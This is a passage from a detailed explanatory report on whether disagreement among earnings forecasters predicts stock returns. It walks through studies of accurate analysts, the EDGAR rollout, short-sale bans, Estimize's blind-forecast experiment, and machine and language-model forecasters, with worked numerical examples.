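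Analysts in the more accurate half stayed slightly more accurate. Their forecasts were 5.7% more accurate than those of all the analysts covering the same company, or 4.2% in a comparison just before the announcement. An analyst who had been in the better half for a company one year was only about 4 percentage points more likely to be there the next. Drake and colleagues also found that accuracy hardly persists. Skill carried over somewhat between companies. Analysts in the better half for one company were in the better half for most of their other companies 54.4% of the time, compared with 48.3% for analysts in general.

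Because the accurate analysts are only part of the group, averaging them alone cancels fewer individual errors. Michaely and colleagues found that their average beat the consensus only when at least four of them covered the company, which usually means eight or more analysts in all. A hypothetical case shows why the number matters. Suppose the accurate half share an error with a variance of 0.50, the consensus of the whole group has a shared error of 0.56, and each analyst adds an individual error with a variance of 0.40:

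| Accurate analysts | All analysts | Error variance, accurate half | Error variance, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

With few analysts, the consensus is more accurate than the average of the more accurate half because it averages out more individual errors. With many, those errors nearly vanish from both averages, and the more accurate half does better because its shared error is smaller. If that half were better only in its individual errors, the number of analysts would make no difference, and dropping the other half would help only if its individual error variance were more than three times as large.

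Michaely and colleagues also found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings surprises measured against the consensus than to surprises measured against the accurate analysts' average, which suggests that investors focus on the consensus. A strategy of buying stocks just before the announcement when the accurate analysts' average was above the consensus, and shorting them when it was below, earned 0.20% over the day of the announcement and the next. It earned 0.24% when limited to large gaps between the accurate and less accurate analysts' forecasts.

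Those returns are too small to profit from. If each trade costs 0.1%, buying a stock and selling it two days later costs 0.2%. Michaely and colleagues themselves warn that the returns may not cover trading costs.

Following the accurate analysts' rating changes looked better. Michaely and colleagues bought stocks that these analysts had upgraded on average in the month of the annual earnings announcement and shorted those they had downgraded. The return over the next month was 1.2% in the introduction to their April 2017 draft, 0.85% in that draft's detailed results, and 0.9% in a September draft. The same strategy earned 0.36% using all analysts' rating changes and no significant return using those of the less accurate half. The portfolio starts the month after the rating change, so its return excludes the immediate price reaction and comes from later drift that an investor could have earned.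 Replacing every stock on both sides each month would cost about 0.4% at 0.1% a trade and 0.8% at 0.2%, which is about half to nearly all of the gain.

In the final version, *Do differences in analyst quality matter for investors relying on consensus information?* (2024), Michaely, Rubin and colleagues still found that accurate analysts beat the consensus at companies with many analysts, but concluded more cautiously that the benefit to investors was not economically significant.

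Disagreement among the accurate analysts predicted how volatile the share price would be, and an investor could profit from this by trading option straddles, which combine a call and a put and gain when the price moves a long way in either direction. It also helped investors profit from post-earnings announcement drift, the tendency of shares to keep moving in the direction of an earnings surprise. In the 2017 drafts, a strategy based on that drift earned 9.4% a year, measured after 11 months, when accurate analysts disagreed more than analysts as a whole. When they disagreed less, the return was not statistically different from zero for most of the period. The accurate analysts were therefore more useful for judging uncertainty than for predicting the direction of earnings surprises.

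Other evidence on skill is divided. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) examined about 460,000 forecasts by 2,810 analysts from 2012 to 2019, at companies with at least ten analysts. The spread of individual analysts' biases was close to what chance would produce, so an analyst who looks unusually optimistic or careful may look that way by chance. But *How Skilled Are Security Analysts?* (2020) examined stock recommendations and found that most analysts are skilled, some much more than others. Picking stocks and forecasting earnings may be different talents, which would also explain why the rating changes in the 2017 drafts earned more than the gaps between forecasts.

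### Other ways to judge an analyst

Average error is a crude measure of usefulness, because an investor can correct a predictable mistake. Suppose one analyst is always 5 cents too low and another misses by 3 cents in a random direction. The second is more accurate, but adding 5 cents to the first analyst's forecast makes it perfect. Ranking analysts by the variance of their errors, rather than the average size, would therefore favor the first. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* found that analysts with more consistent errors moved prices more, and that consistency had two to four times the effect of accuracy.

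Price targets allow a more direct test, because an investor can trade on them. Cartea and Jin (2025) ran this test in *Alpha in Analysts*, using daily targets from January 1999 to November 2024. According to LeCompte's *Exploiting Analyst Stock Price Targets*, Cartea and Jin turned each analyst's targets into a portfolio every month, buying stocks with positive implied returns and shorting those with negative ones, in proportion to the implied return. If an analyst expects returns of +20%, +30% and −10% on three stocks, the portfolio weights are 50%, 75% and −25%. They compared each portfolio with an equally weighted portfolio of the same stocks, which removes the effect of covering a strong industry.

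They then predicted each analyst's return for the next month from six measures of past performance and coverage, using only earlier data, and put more money into the analysts with the highest predictions. This favors analysts who have made money, whether or not they disagreed with others. But the largest positions within each portfolio go to the most extreme targets, and Palley and colleagues found that extreme targets on disputed stocks are often stale. The method therefore depends on picking analysts who keep their targets up to date. It also enlarges an analyst's positions when their positive and negative forecasts nearly cancel out. Expected returns of +20% and −18% would become positions of 1,000% and −900%, unless the researchers capped them.

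The investment newsletter klementoninvesting describes a different approach, by Naman Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University, in *Which analysts add value?* Kumar measured how much each analyst improves the group using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who work together. An analyst's Shapley value is the average of what they add on joining the group, taken over every order in which the analysts could have joined.

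Suppose a company reports earnings of $2.10, up from $1.90 last year. Analysts A and B both forecast $2.00, and C forecasts $2.30:

| Forecasts in the average | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None (last year's earnings) | $1.90 | 20 cents |
| A or B alone | $2.00 | 10 cents |
| C alone | $2.30 | 20 cents |
| A and B | $2.00 | 10 cents |
| C with either A or B | $2.15 | 5 cents |
| All three | $2.10 | 0 cents |

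The three analysts together remove an error of 20 cents. C removes none of it when added first, 5 cents when added second and 10 cents when added last, an average of 5 cents. A and B are credited with 7.5 cents each. C therefore gets a quarter of the credit, even though C's forecast is no more accurate than last year's figure. Dropping C would also increase the group's error more than dropping A or B, because A and B duplicate each other.

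According to the newsletter, Kumar found that analysts who deviated more from the consensus tended to add more value, as did more experienced analysts. Forecast accuracy was unrelated to value added. Star analysts and those at large brokers added less value on average. Butler, Markov and Kraft used broker size as one of the traits for weighting forecasts, so a trait that helps predict earnings may be a poor guide to who brings new information. The analysts who added the most value published either very soon after an earnings release or very late. Value added was also high in times of turmoil, such as the 2008–09 financial crisis.

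Kumar provides the most direct evidence that dissent itself can be valuable. But a Shapley value measures an analyst's past contribution. In the example, C gets credit because the company reported $2.10. If it had reported $1.95, C would have made the average worse. To use these values as weights, an investor would have to know that the analysts who improved the average most last year will do so again. Accuracy persists only weakly, which is a reason to doubt that they will.

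### Distance, skill and recency

Michaely and colleagues' data also allow a rough comparison between choosing better analysts and using newer forecasts. The average error of the consensus fell from 2.6% of the share price 300 days before the announcement to 1.2% the day before, or from $1.04 to 48 cents for a $40 share. The accurate analysts' error on the last day was 1.15%, or 46 cents. Ten months of news therefore reduced the error by 56 cents, and choosing the better analysts reduced it by another 2 cents. The accurate analysts' forecasts 30 days before the announcement were already more accurate than the final consensus, so an investor who follows them gets at least that accuracy roughly a month earlier.

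Recency is therefore the best justified reason to give a forecast extra weight, and investors can observe it. Differences in timing can also look like disagreement. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes two analysts with equally good models and data who publish different forecasts only because one has newer information. It also warns that when everyone's information is old, forecasts may converge on similar long-run expectations, so that analysts agree while knowing little about the present. LSEG's SmartEstimates exclude stale forecasts.

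Chen and Jiang built their consensus by weighting each forecast by the inverse of its age in days, so three forecasts that are 1, 10 and 30 days old would get weights of 88%, 9% and 3%. This is close to using the latest forecast alone, and it would give a single careless analyst too much influence. They report similar results when they weight all forecasts equally, so their finding that analysts exaggerate doesn't depend on the weighting.

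An analyst's skill justifies a smaller adjustment, mainly at companies with many analysts. A forecast deserves no extra weight for being far from the mean, because that distance can just as easily come from good information, exaggeration or neglect. As with stale price targets, even an analyst with a good record may differ from the consensus only because the forecast is old.

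## Experiments: the EDGAR rollout and the Estimize blind test

Most of the evidence so far compares stocks or analysts that differ in several ways at once. High-dispersion companies tend to be smaller, deeper in debt and harder to forecast. If trouble at a company both widens the spread of analysts' forecasts and lowers its share price, sorting stocks by dispersion will link dispersion to low returns even if disagreement has no effect. Analysts whose forecasts differ from the consensus may also differ from their colleagues in skill or timing.

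An experiment changes one thing for some companies or forecasters, for reasons unrelated to their own condition, and compares them with the rest. In the 1990s, US regulators put company filings online in stages through EDGAR, which bears on the market disagreement hypothesis. In another experiment, the forecasting site Estimize hid users' forecasts from other users, which bears on the information claim.

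### Company filings go online

Until the mid-1990s, US companies mailed their accounts and other required filings to the SEC on paper. To read them, investors had to visit a reference room in Chicago, New York or Washington, or pay a data vendor. Chang, Hsiao and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Disagreement Models*, calculate that one vendor would have charged $145 in page fees alone for Ford's 1994 annual report.

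Between April 1993 and May 1996, the SEC moved companies to EDGAR, its electronic filing system, in ten waves. From January 1994, anyone could read the electronic filings online for free. The SEC put more of the large companies in the early waves but otherwise assigned companies to waves at random. Companies in the later waves learned their dates only a few months ahead.

Easier access could reduce disagreement in several ways. Standard documents leave less room for different interpretations, and overconfident investors can check their views against reported numbers. Analysts also have less freedom to skew their forecasts when clients can look up the accounts.

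Chang and colleagues matched 1,694 companies that joined EDGAR with companies of similar size that had not yet joined, followed each pair for nine quarters, and compared the changes in the two groups. If dispersion fell by 10% among the companies that joined and by 4% among those that had not, the estimated effect of EDGAR would be a reduction of 6 percentage points. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in interest rates, cancels out.

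In the year after companies joined EDGAR, the standard deviation of analysts' earnings forecasts, divided by the share price, fell by about a fifth for the next quarter's earnings and about a quarter for the current year's. Dividing by the share price avoids the inflated ratios that come from dividing by a mean forecast close to zero. Disagreement fell most where it had been widest.

The paper's coefficient implies that investors also traded about 26% fewer shares in the three days around earnings announcements. The paper reports this decline as 3.7%, which is a percentage of the logarithm of trading volume. Short interest fell too, but only by about 0.03% of a company's shares.

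### Price corrections and crashes

Under Miller's argument, a disputed stock should lose value when news brings opinions closer together. Chang and colleagues therefore looked at returns over the three days around a company's first earnings announcement after it joined EDGAR. Stocks of companies that had joined returned 1.9 percentage points less than those of companies still waiting to join. Around the first analyst forecast, they returned 0.7 to 0.9 points less.

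The same companies had already done 0.7 to 0.8 points worse around earnings announcements in the quarter before joining, which weakens these results. That gap was not statistically significant, but the change from one quarter to the next is only about one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

The pattern across companies is more convincing. A stock usually becomes harder to short when institutions sell it. The estimated shortfall around the earnings announcement was about 4.4 points when institutional ownership had fallen by 5 percentage points in the previous quarter, and there was none when it had risen by 5 points.

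Chang and colleagues also tested Hong and Stein's 2003 theory of crashes. When pessimists can't sell short, other investors know the pessimists value the stock below its price, but not how far below. If the price slips and the pessimists still don't buy, everyone learns that their view was worse than expected, and the price drops sharply. Optimists can always buy, so there is no hidden good news to cause a similar jump upward.

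The table shows how often companies had at least one extreme daily fall in a quarter. Each row defines "extreme" by how rarely a normal distribution would produce such a fall. The last three columns show the change over the year after joining, in percentage points.

| Expected frequency of the fall | Companies affected, before joining | Change, all companies | Change, few institutional owners | Change, other companies |
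|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of days | 7.9% | −2.7 | −6.1 | −1.2 |
| 0.1% of days | 16.8% | −4.2 | −5.1 | −2.9 |
| 1% of days | 54.4% | −3.8 | −9.5 | −1.3 |

Companies with few institutional owners are the 30% with the lowest institutional ownership for their size. Crashes became less common mostly among these companies, as expected if short-sale constraints matter, although the difference in the middle row is not significant. The fall in disagreement had no detectable effect on extreme price rises, so share prices did not simply become less volatile.

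### What else EDGAR changed

EDGAR reduced investors' disagreement, but it also gave them more information. In earlier work, three of the same researchers found that analysts' forecasts became less biased after companies joined EDGAR. That alone could lower the price of a stock whose buyers had trusted an inflated consensus, even if nobody disagreed about it. Under Johnson's option model, if filings reduce uncertainty about an indebted company's assets, its shares should lose value even if they weren't mispriced. Neither explanation obviously accounts for the larger effects at companies with less institutional ownership, so Miller's argument fits better.

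Chang and colleagues then used the timing of the EDGAR rollout to isolate changes in disagreement and estimate the effect of disagreement itself on crashes. They paired each of six measures of disagreement with each of five measures of crash risk. All 30 estimates had the expected sign and 25 were statistically significant, but the estimates are not independent because they all rely on the same event. They are also valid only if EDGAR reduced crashes solely by reducing disagreement.

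The main rival theory is that managers hoard bad news until it comes out all at once. Chang and colleagues checked six measures of how companies report their results, including how often they later corrected their earnings, and found no change after companies joined EDGAR, though they acknowledge that other measures might have changed. Guo and others (2019) found more conservative accounting after EDGAR, but Chang and colleagues object that this work used the SEC's preliminary dates and did not match companies by size.

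The companies in the study were small, worth $179 million on average when a typical listed company was worth $792 million. Disagreement is probably wider at small companies, so the effects may be weaker across the whole market. The experiment also gives investors no trading rule, because it shows what happened when disagreement fell, and someone holding a disputed stock seldom knows when that will happen.

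### Changing the rules on short selling

A change in how easily pessimists can trade also provides a test of Miller's argument. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC banned short selling of 797 financial stocks for 14 trading days. *Short Sale Constraints, Dispersion of Opinion, and Market Quality* (Autore, Billingsley and Kovacs, 2009) compares the banned stocks with one another, because the crisis was affecting financial companies differently from the rest of the market. If Miller is right, the ban should have raised the prices of disputed stocks most, and the gap should have closed afterward.

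That is roughly what happened. Stocks with forecast dispersion one standard deviation higher had abnormal returns 4.9 percentage points higher over the ban and the day before it. Dispersion made no significant difference in the three weeks after the ban or over the six weeks as a whole. The published version, *The 2008 short sale ban*, reports that the stocks that gained most when the ban began did worse when it ended. The effect appeared only among stocks that were not already hard to short, which makes sense because a ban changes little for the others.

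The evidence has weaknesses. Without statistical controls, the quarter of stocks with the highest dispersion beat the quarter with the lowest by only 2 to 3 points during the ban, and the difference was not significant. Short sellers were also buying back shares to close their positions, especially in disputed stocks, which would raise prices temporarily even if Miller were wrong. Autore and colleagues controlled for changes in short interest but had figures for only one date during the ban.

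Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, in *Shackling Short Sellers*, found that short selling of large companies fell by about 77% during the ban, yet prices appeared unaffected. That fits Diamond and Verrecchia's model, in which traders allow for the missing pessimists. The ban could still have raised disputed stocks relative to others without affecting the average stock, but only if it lowered some prices. Autore and colleagues found that the stocks that became most expensive to trade lost value.

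Investors in Hong Kong can sell short only stocks on an official list, which allows a test in the opposite direction. Chang, Cheng and Yu (2007), in *Short-Sales Constraints and Price Discovery*, studied what happened when stocks joined the list. They concluded that the stocks had been overpriced, and more so where opinions were more dispersed. But stocks did not join the list at random. Returns also became more volatile and less positively skewed once short selling was allowed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that short-sale constraints cause crashes.

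The closest thing to a randomized test of short selling was a US pilot program under Regulation SHO. US exchanges had long restricted short selling when a share's price was falling, under what was known as the uptick rule or tick test. From May 2005, the SEC suspended this restriction for about 1,000 companies, taking every third stock from a list ranked by trading volume. According to LeCompte's *Implications of Short Selling with No Tick Test*, a 2007 paper by Min Zhao found that the suspension reduced or even eliminated the overpricing of stocks that analysts disagreed about. The effect was weaker for companies with traded options, which already gave pessimists another way to bet against the stock.

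Zhao's result supports Miller, but it covers only eight months of 2005, and the effect is surprisingly large. The uptick rule is unlikely to have caused much overpricing, because a short seller could usually wait a moment for the price to rise.

### What Estimize users saw

Estimize, founded in 2011, is a website where anyone can forecast company earnings. In Da and Huang's *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019), about a third of the users studied were professional analysts, and many of the rest were students or worked in information technology. The site normally showed users the current consensus and everyone else's forecasts. It also logged which pages each user opened, so Da and Huang could tell who had looked at the other forecasts before making their own.

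The Estimize study covered 2,147 quarterly earnings reports between March 2012 and March 2015, each with at least ten forecasts. Users who had looked at other users' forecasts were more accurate by about 0.7 cents a share, or 0.3 cents after allowing for differences between individuals. But the average forecast was worse when more users had looked. It was an estimated 3.8 cents further from the reported earnings if everyone had looked than if nobody had, a large difference when the median error was only 3 cents. For the same company and quarter, the average forecast of users who had not looked was more accurate than the average of those who had in 59% of cases.

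To see how both can be true, note that the squared error of an average can be split into two parts:

$$(\bar f - z)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - z)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

Here z is the reported earnings, the f's are the individual forecasts, and f̄ is their average. The error of the average is how wrong the individual forecasts are minus how much they differ from one another.

Suppose a company reports earnings of $2.00, and four users working alone would forecast $1.80, $2.00, $2.10 and $2.30. The early forecasts on the site average $2.15, and each user who sees that figure moves 60% of the way toward it:

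| | Working alone | After seeing $2.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | $1.80, $2.00, $2.10, $2.30 | $2.01, $2.09, $2.13, $2.21 |
| Average forecast | $2.05 | $2.11 |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 350 | 173 |
| Average squared distance from the average forecast | 325 | 52 |
| Squared error of the average forecast | 25 | 121 |

(The last three rows are in squared cents.) The individual forecasts improve, but their average goes from 5 cents too high to 11 cents too high because every forecaster has moved toward the same mistake.

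Looking also made users exaggerate less. Under the regression Chen and Jiang used, an investor should keep 58% of the gap between a user's forecast and the consensus if the user had not looked, and 85% if the user had.

Da and Huang also ranked users by how often others viewed their forecasts, using the method Google developed to rank web pages. The most influential users were no more accurate than others, yet people who looked at the site relied even more on the consensus when it included several of their forecasts. When influential users forecast above the consensus on a day the share price fell, the final consensus tended to be less accurate.

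### The blind test

Users chose whether to look at others' forecasts, so those who looked may have had little information of their own. To rule this out, Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid its consensus and all other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had made a forecast. These users could still see the Wall Street consensus.

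Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the one made closest in time by a user who could see everything. They kept the 103 earnings reports with at least 15 such pairs. The two groups of forecasters had similar experience and past accuracy. Individually, the users who could see everything were about 0.2 cents more accurate, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 reports.

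A result of 62 wins out of 103 is a modest margin. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, but if each average were equally likely to win, 62 or more wins would happen about 2% of the time. The result is probably real, though less certain than they suggest.

The blind users could revise their forecasts as soon as the site showed them what others had forecast. In the pilot round of 13 stocks, Da and Huang compared the same users' forecasts before and after they saw the consensus. After seeing it, users put roughly half as much weight on their own information. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one.

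However, the median improvement was only a tenth of a cent. The ten improvements added up to about 3.2 cents, but the two losses in accuracy added up to about the same amount, nearly all of it from the drug company Gilead. So blind forecasting helped more often than it hurt in the pilot, but it did not reduce the average error.

### Estimize changes its rules

Estimize found the results convincing enough to hide other users' forecasts from everyone, starting in November 2015. Da and Huang compared the site's consensus with the Wall Street consensus before March 2015 and after the change, using the same 1,641 stocks and the same quarters of the year. The table shows how often the Estimize consensus was the more accurate of the two:

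| Estimize forecasts per company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 56.7% | 64.1% |
| 10 or fewer | 54.9% | 64.2% |
| 11 to 30 | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| More than 30 | 62.4% | 66.7% |

The improvement was largest for companies with few forecasts and not statistically significant for those with more than 30. Unlike the experiment, this comparison has no control group, because the whole site changed at once. The higher success rate fits the experiment's results, but part of it may have come from better forecasters joining Estimize or Wall Street analysts becoming less accurate.

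The blind test was only partly blind because every user could still see the Wall Street consensus, so any error in it could spread to the whole crowd. Da and Huang left it visible because hiding it might lead to many uninformed guesses, though it might also improve the average further.

### What the blind test means for dissenters

In the Estimize experiment, an equal-weighted average of forecasts was more accurate when users made them without seeing the others. The average improved because users had formed their opinions separately. No forecast got extra weight for being far from the rest, so the experiment did not test whether following dissenters works. If anything, the results are evidence against such extra weight, since users who had not seen the other forecasts exaggerated more and were individually less accurate.

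Investors cannot make Wall Street analysts forecast blind. Analysts have usually read one another's reports before they publish, and reweighting their forecasts cannot recover information that the analysts left out. An investor could favor the earliest forecasts after news, when there is less to copy, but these are also the first to go out of date. The evidence on recency suggests that favoring them would often do more harm than good.

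Da and Huang measured errors in earnings forecasts, not stock returns. They cite research showing that share prices respond to earnings surprises measured against the Estimize consensus, even after controlling for the surprise relative to Wall Street forecasts. Investors' expectations therefore seem to include some of what Estimize users know, so the price may already reflect part of the better forecast before a company reports.

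## Disagreement among machine forecasts and AI analysts

Researchers can control what data a computer model receives and create as many model forecasters as they like for every listed company. They cannot stop Wall Street analysts from reading one another's reports. Since 2023, several studies have used models to measure disagreement without human analysts. The largest supports the market disagreement hypothesis. Studies of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are less encouraging, because these models often disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the company.

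### A hundred simulated investors

Bali, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Forecast Disagreement*, simulated 100 investors and gave each one 76 of 153 characteristics of US stocks, such as size, recent return and price relative to book value. Each investor used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to learn how those characteristics had related to returns over the previous ten years, and then forecast every stock's return for the next month. A stock's machine forecast disagreement is the standard deviation of its 100 forecasts.

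A simplified example shows which stocks the investors disagree about most. Suppose there are four characteristics, and each investor knows two of them and forecasts a stock's extra return by adding up what those two imply. For stock A, the four characteristics imply extra returns of +0.4, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.4 percentage points. For stock B, they imply +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Anyone who knew all four would forecast zero for both stocks. But across the six possible pairs, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.46 for A but only 0.12 for B. Machine disagreement therefore comes from public data alone, and it is high when those data point strongly in opposite directions, as they might for a very cheap stock whose price has been falling.

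Bali and colleagues sorted stocks into ten groups by this measure from August 1976 to December 2022, leaving out financial companies, utilities and stocks below $5. The table shows how much more the lowest group earned than the highest, in percentage points a month, with t-statistics in parentheses:

| Stocks sorted by | Weighted by market value | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Machine forecast disagreement | 1.14 (4.33) | 1.32 (5.61) |
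| Dispersion of analysts' forecasts | 0.42 (1.58) | 0.79 (3.75) |

The machine measure predicts returns better than the analyst measure, and it still works when large companies count for most of the portfolio. Part of its advantage may be precision, because chance moves a standard deviation calculated from 100 forecasts by only about 7%, far less than one calculated from a handful of analysts' forecasts. The two measures also differ in substance, since their correlation is only 23%.

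The results on short selling fit Miller's argument closely. Among the third of stocks with the highest borrowing fees, high-disagreement stocks had an alpha 2.30 points a month lower than low-disagreement stocks, compared with a difference of 0.07 points among the third with the lowest fees. Data on borrowing fees mostly start in the 2000s, so this result probably comes from years when the ordinary dispersion effect had faded. The gap was also more than twice as large on earnings announcement days as on other days, which suggests that investors were correcting mistakes.

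A short seller could not have kept all of the 2.30 points, which come to almost 28% a year, because the average borrowing fee that Daniel and colleagues report for very small companies in 2023 was even higher. Among stocks with low borrowing fees, machine disagreement offered practically no return.

The measure may also not capture disagreement at all, because no real investor holds any of the 100 views. High-disagreement stocks are smaller, harder to trade and more volatile, and many of the 153 characteristics already predict returns on their own. Bali and colleagues partly address this by controlling for profitability, momentum, volatility and other known predictors. The relation between machine disagreement and returns remained, whereas the relation for analyst disagreement seems to disappear after controlling for profitability. They also found effects of similar size outside the United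 States. According to Bali's website, the paper is forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*.

Bali, Kelly and Mörke (2026), in *Volatility Disagreement in the Options Market*, sorted option straddles, hedged against small price moves, by how much machine forecasts of each stock's volatility disagreed. The long-short return was −5.14% a month, so options on the most disputed stocks seem to have been too expensive. However, trading costs for single-company options are high and could take much of that return.

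### How MASS combines its agents

Guo and colleagues used language models instead of decision trees. They tested a version of MASS with 512 agents, 32 of each of 16 types. Each type receives its own kinds of data, such as valuation ratios or news headlines. Every trading day, a language model writes an investment strategy for each type, using economic figures such as interest rates and inflation. Each agent uses its type's strategy to choose stocks from a random part of the market.

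The system then calculates, for each stock, the fraction V of each type's agents that chose it. Each type i also has a weight d, and the weights add up to 1. They enter both parts of the signal, w m − (1 − w)σ:

$$m = \sum_i d_i V_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i (V_i - m)^2}$$

Suppose there are four types with equal weights:

| Stock | Fraction choosing it, by type | m | σ | Signal, w = 0.5 | Signal, w = 0.2 |
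|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| C | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

When w is 0.5, stock C ranks above stock B, although half of all agents chose B and only 15% chose C. When w is 0.2, C also ranks above D, the most popular stock of the four. A stock that no agent chose would score zero and still rank above B. At that setting, the signal mostly measures how much the types agree, even when they agree that a stock is unattractive.

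MASS adjusts the weights d each day, searching for those that would have made its recent signals match later returns most closely. Suppose the two types that like stock B have recently done well, and their weights rise to 45% each while the other two fall to 5% each. B's m rises to 0.82, its σ falls to 0.24, and its signal rises to 0.29, above stock A's.

MASS therefore combines the two claims about disagreement. Its formula penalizes disputed stocks, in line with the market disagreement hypothesis. Its reweighting gives more weight to forecasters with a good recent record, in line with the information claim, and can cause a disputed stock to rank highly.

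### What the MASS results depend on

In 2023, the rank information coefficients were 8.16% for the SSE 50, an index of large Shanghai companies, 6.50% for the broader CSI 300, and 7.62% for the ChiNext 100, an index of growth companies in Shenzhen. (A coefficient of 8.16% is a correlation of 0.0816.) Guo and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version of MASS | SSE 50 | CSI 300 | ChiNext 100 |
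|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.16 | 6.50 | 7.62 |
| Without economic data | 5.25 | 2.57 | 2.26 |
| Without a separate pool of stocks for each agent | 1.65 | Too much text for the model | Too much text for the model |
| Without reweighting | 0.76 | 0.36 | 2.88 |
| Without the disagreement term | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The table gives no direct evidence that penalizing disagreement helps, because no test removed the penalty. In the test without reweighting, every type counted equally and the penalty was presumably still in the formula, but the signal predicted almost nothing on two of the three indexes. That result is discouraging for the hypothesis that the penalty helps, and most of the performance seems to depend on the reweighting.

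The CSI 300 figures in that row need checking because they match those of a rival system, TradingAgents, to within 0.01 on all four measures of accuracy. Two different systems are very unlikely to produce such similar results by chance, so one set may be a copying error.

The choice of w is another weakness. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the SSE 50 and the CSI 300 but to 0.2 for the ChiNext 100. They explain that prices on ChiNext often stay high despite weak company results, so avoiding disagreement works better there than following popular choices. That may be true, but they do not report choosing the value on earlier data, and if they chose it after seeing the 2023 results, those results would overstate how well the method works. They also report that performance is only moderately sensitive to w. If so, the disagreement term may not matter much.

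The comparison with simpler methods is more favorable to the formula. One method, following Bali and colleagues, trained decision-tree models on different characteristics and combined them with the same signal. It scored 3.25%, 5.20% and 2.94%. Its score on the CSI 300 was 80% of what MASS achieved with 512 language-model agents. Another method, labeled as a disagreement indicator, scored 3.82%, 3.84% and −0.94%, but it measured how stable a company's profitability was, so little can be learned from it about the dispersion of analysts' forecasts.

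Seven of the eleven authors work at Zhengren Quant, a Beijing investment firm, which gives them an interest in good results. But they have published their code, so others can run the missing test.

### Models that may already know the answer

The language model in MASS came out in September 2024, so its training data may have included news about how Chinese stocks did in 2023, which could have influenced the agents' choices. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the first quarter of 2025. The rank information coefficients were 4.50% for the SSE 50, 3.91% for the CSI 300 and 5.19% for the CSI A500, a newer index of 500 companies.

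These are still good results, but those for the two indexes tested in both periods fell by 45% and 40%. Hindsight or a less favorable market could explain the drop. The quarter had only about 57 trading days. If those days were independent, the t-statistics would be about 1.8, 2.8 and 4.2, so the result for the SSE 50 could be due to chance.

Older machine-learning methods can have the same problem. In *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) reexamined a study by van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, in which a random forest predicted analysts' errors and trading on its predictions earned an alpha of 1.54% a month. Zhang and colleagues traced the profit to information that was not available at the time. Without that information, the alpha disappeared, and other machine-learning models did not restore it. This weakens the case that investors can profit by correcting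 the consensus with a machine forecast. It does not directly affect the results of Bali and colleagues, who trained their models only on earlier returns.

One check is to look only at returns after a model's training data end. Lv did this for four language models used to read analysts' reports, and the long-short portfolios still earned between 1.76% and 5.28% a month.

A stricter method is to record the forecasts before the returns happen. *Talking to Digital Twins* (Bowles, Duch and Sorescu, 2026) did this with "digital twins" of people who post investment advice on X. Each twin is a language model that receives a person's account description and recent posts and answers questions as that person might. Every day, the researchers asked the twins whether to buy, hold or sell each stock in a list of large companies. When the real person recommended a stock on the same day, the twin's recommendation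 matched 91.5% of the time.

Most of the answers concerned stocks that the real person had not mentioned. For those stocks, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of buys minus the share of sells preceded returns 0.24 points higher over five trading days and 0.50 points higher over ten. But returns tended to be lower after days when the twins were optimistic about stocks as a whole. The interviews also record which stocks the twins disagree about, so researchers could use them to test the market disagreement hypothesis without hindsight. However, such interviews became possible only a few years ago, so the evidence covers a short period.

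### Agreement and easy forecasts

An investor who consults several AI models might take their agreement as a sign that the forecast is reliable. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested this with 928 forecasts from iPulse AI, an investment research platform where Ramdowar works. Seven AI advisers, all running on Google's Gemini models but with different instructions, forecast the returns of 232 stocks and other assets over roughly three months in 2026. Ramdowar sorted the forecasts by how much the advisers disagreed and compared the average forecast with a prediction that the price would not change. The errors are in percentage points:

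| Disagreement among advisers | Error of their average forecast | Error of predicting no change | Past volatility of the assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | 14.31 |
| Second | 13.14 | 13.09 | 16.91 |
| Third | 16.10 | 15.81 | 21.21 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | 30.03 |

The advisers were about twice as accurate when they agreed, but a forecast made without them was also about twice as accurate in those cases. They agreed mainly about assets with stable prices, which are easier to forecast. The average error was 7.97 points for the least volatile quarter of assets, compared with 10.31 for the quarter with the least disagreement, but this advantage disappeared when Ramdowar left out one of the four forecast dates.

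The advisers forecast small moves, with a median of about 3 points up or down, so their errors were bound to be close to those from predicting no change. The comparison is therefore a weak test of whether disagreement adds information, but it does show why raw accuracy is misleading. Doukas and colleagues make a similar complaint about research on human analysts, since the dispersion of their forecasts may reflect uncertainty more than disagreement.

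Agreement on direction was no more dependable. When at least six of the seven advisers agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, the direction of their average forecast was right 53% of the time. When fewer agreed, it was right 44% of the time. But using the most common direction instead of the average forecast raised that 44% to 54%, and the apparent benefit of agreement disappeared.

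### Why language models disagree

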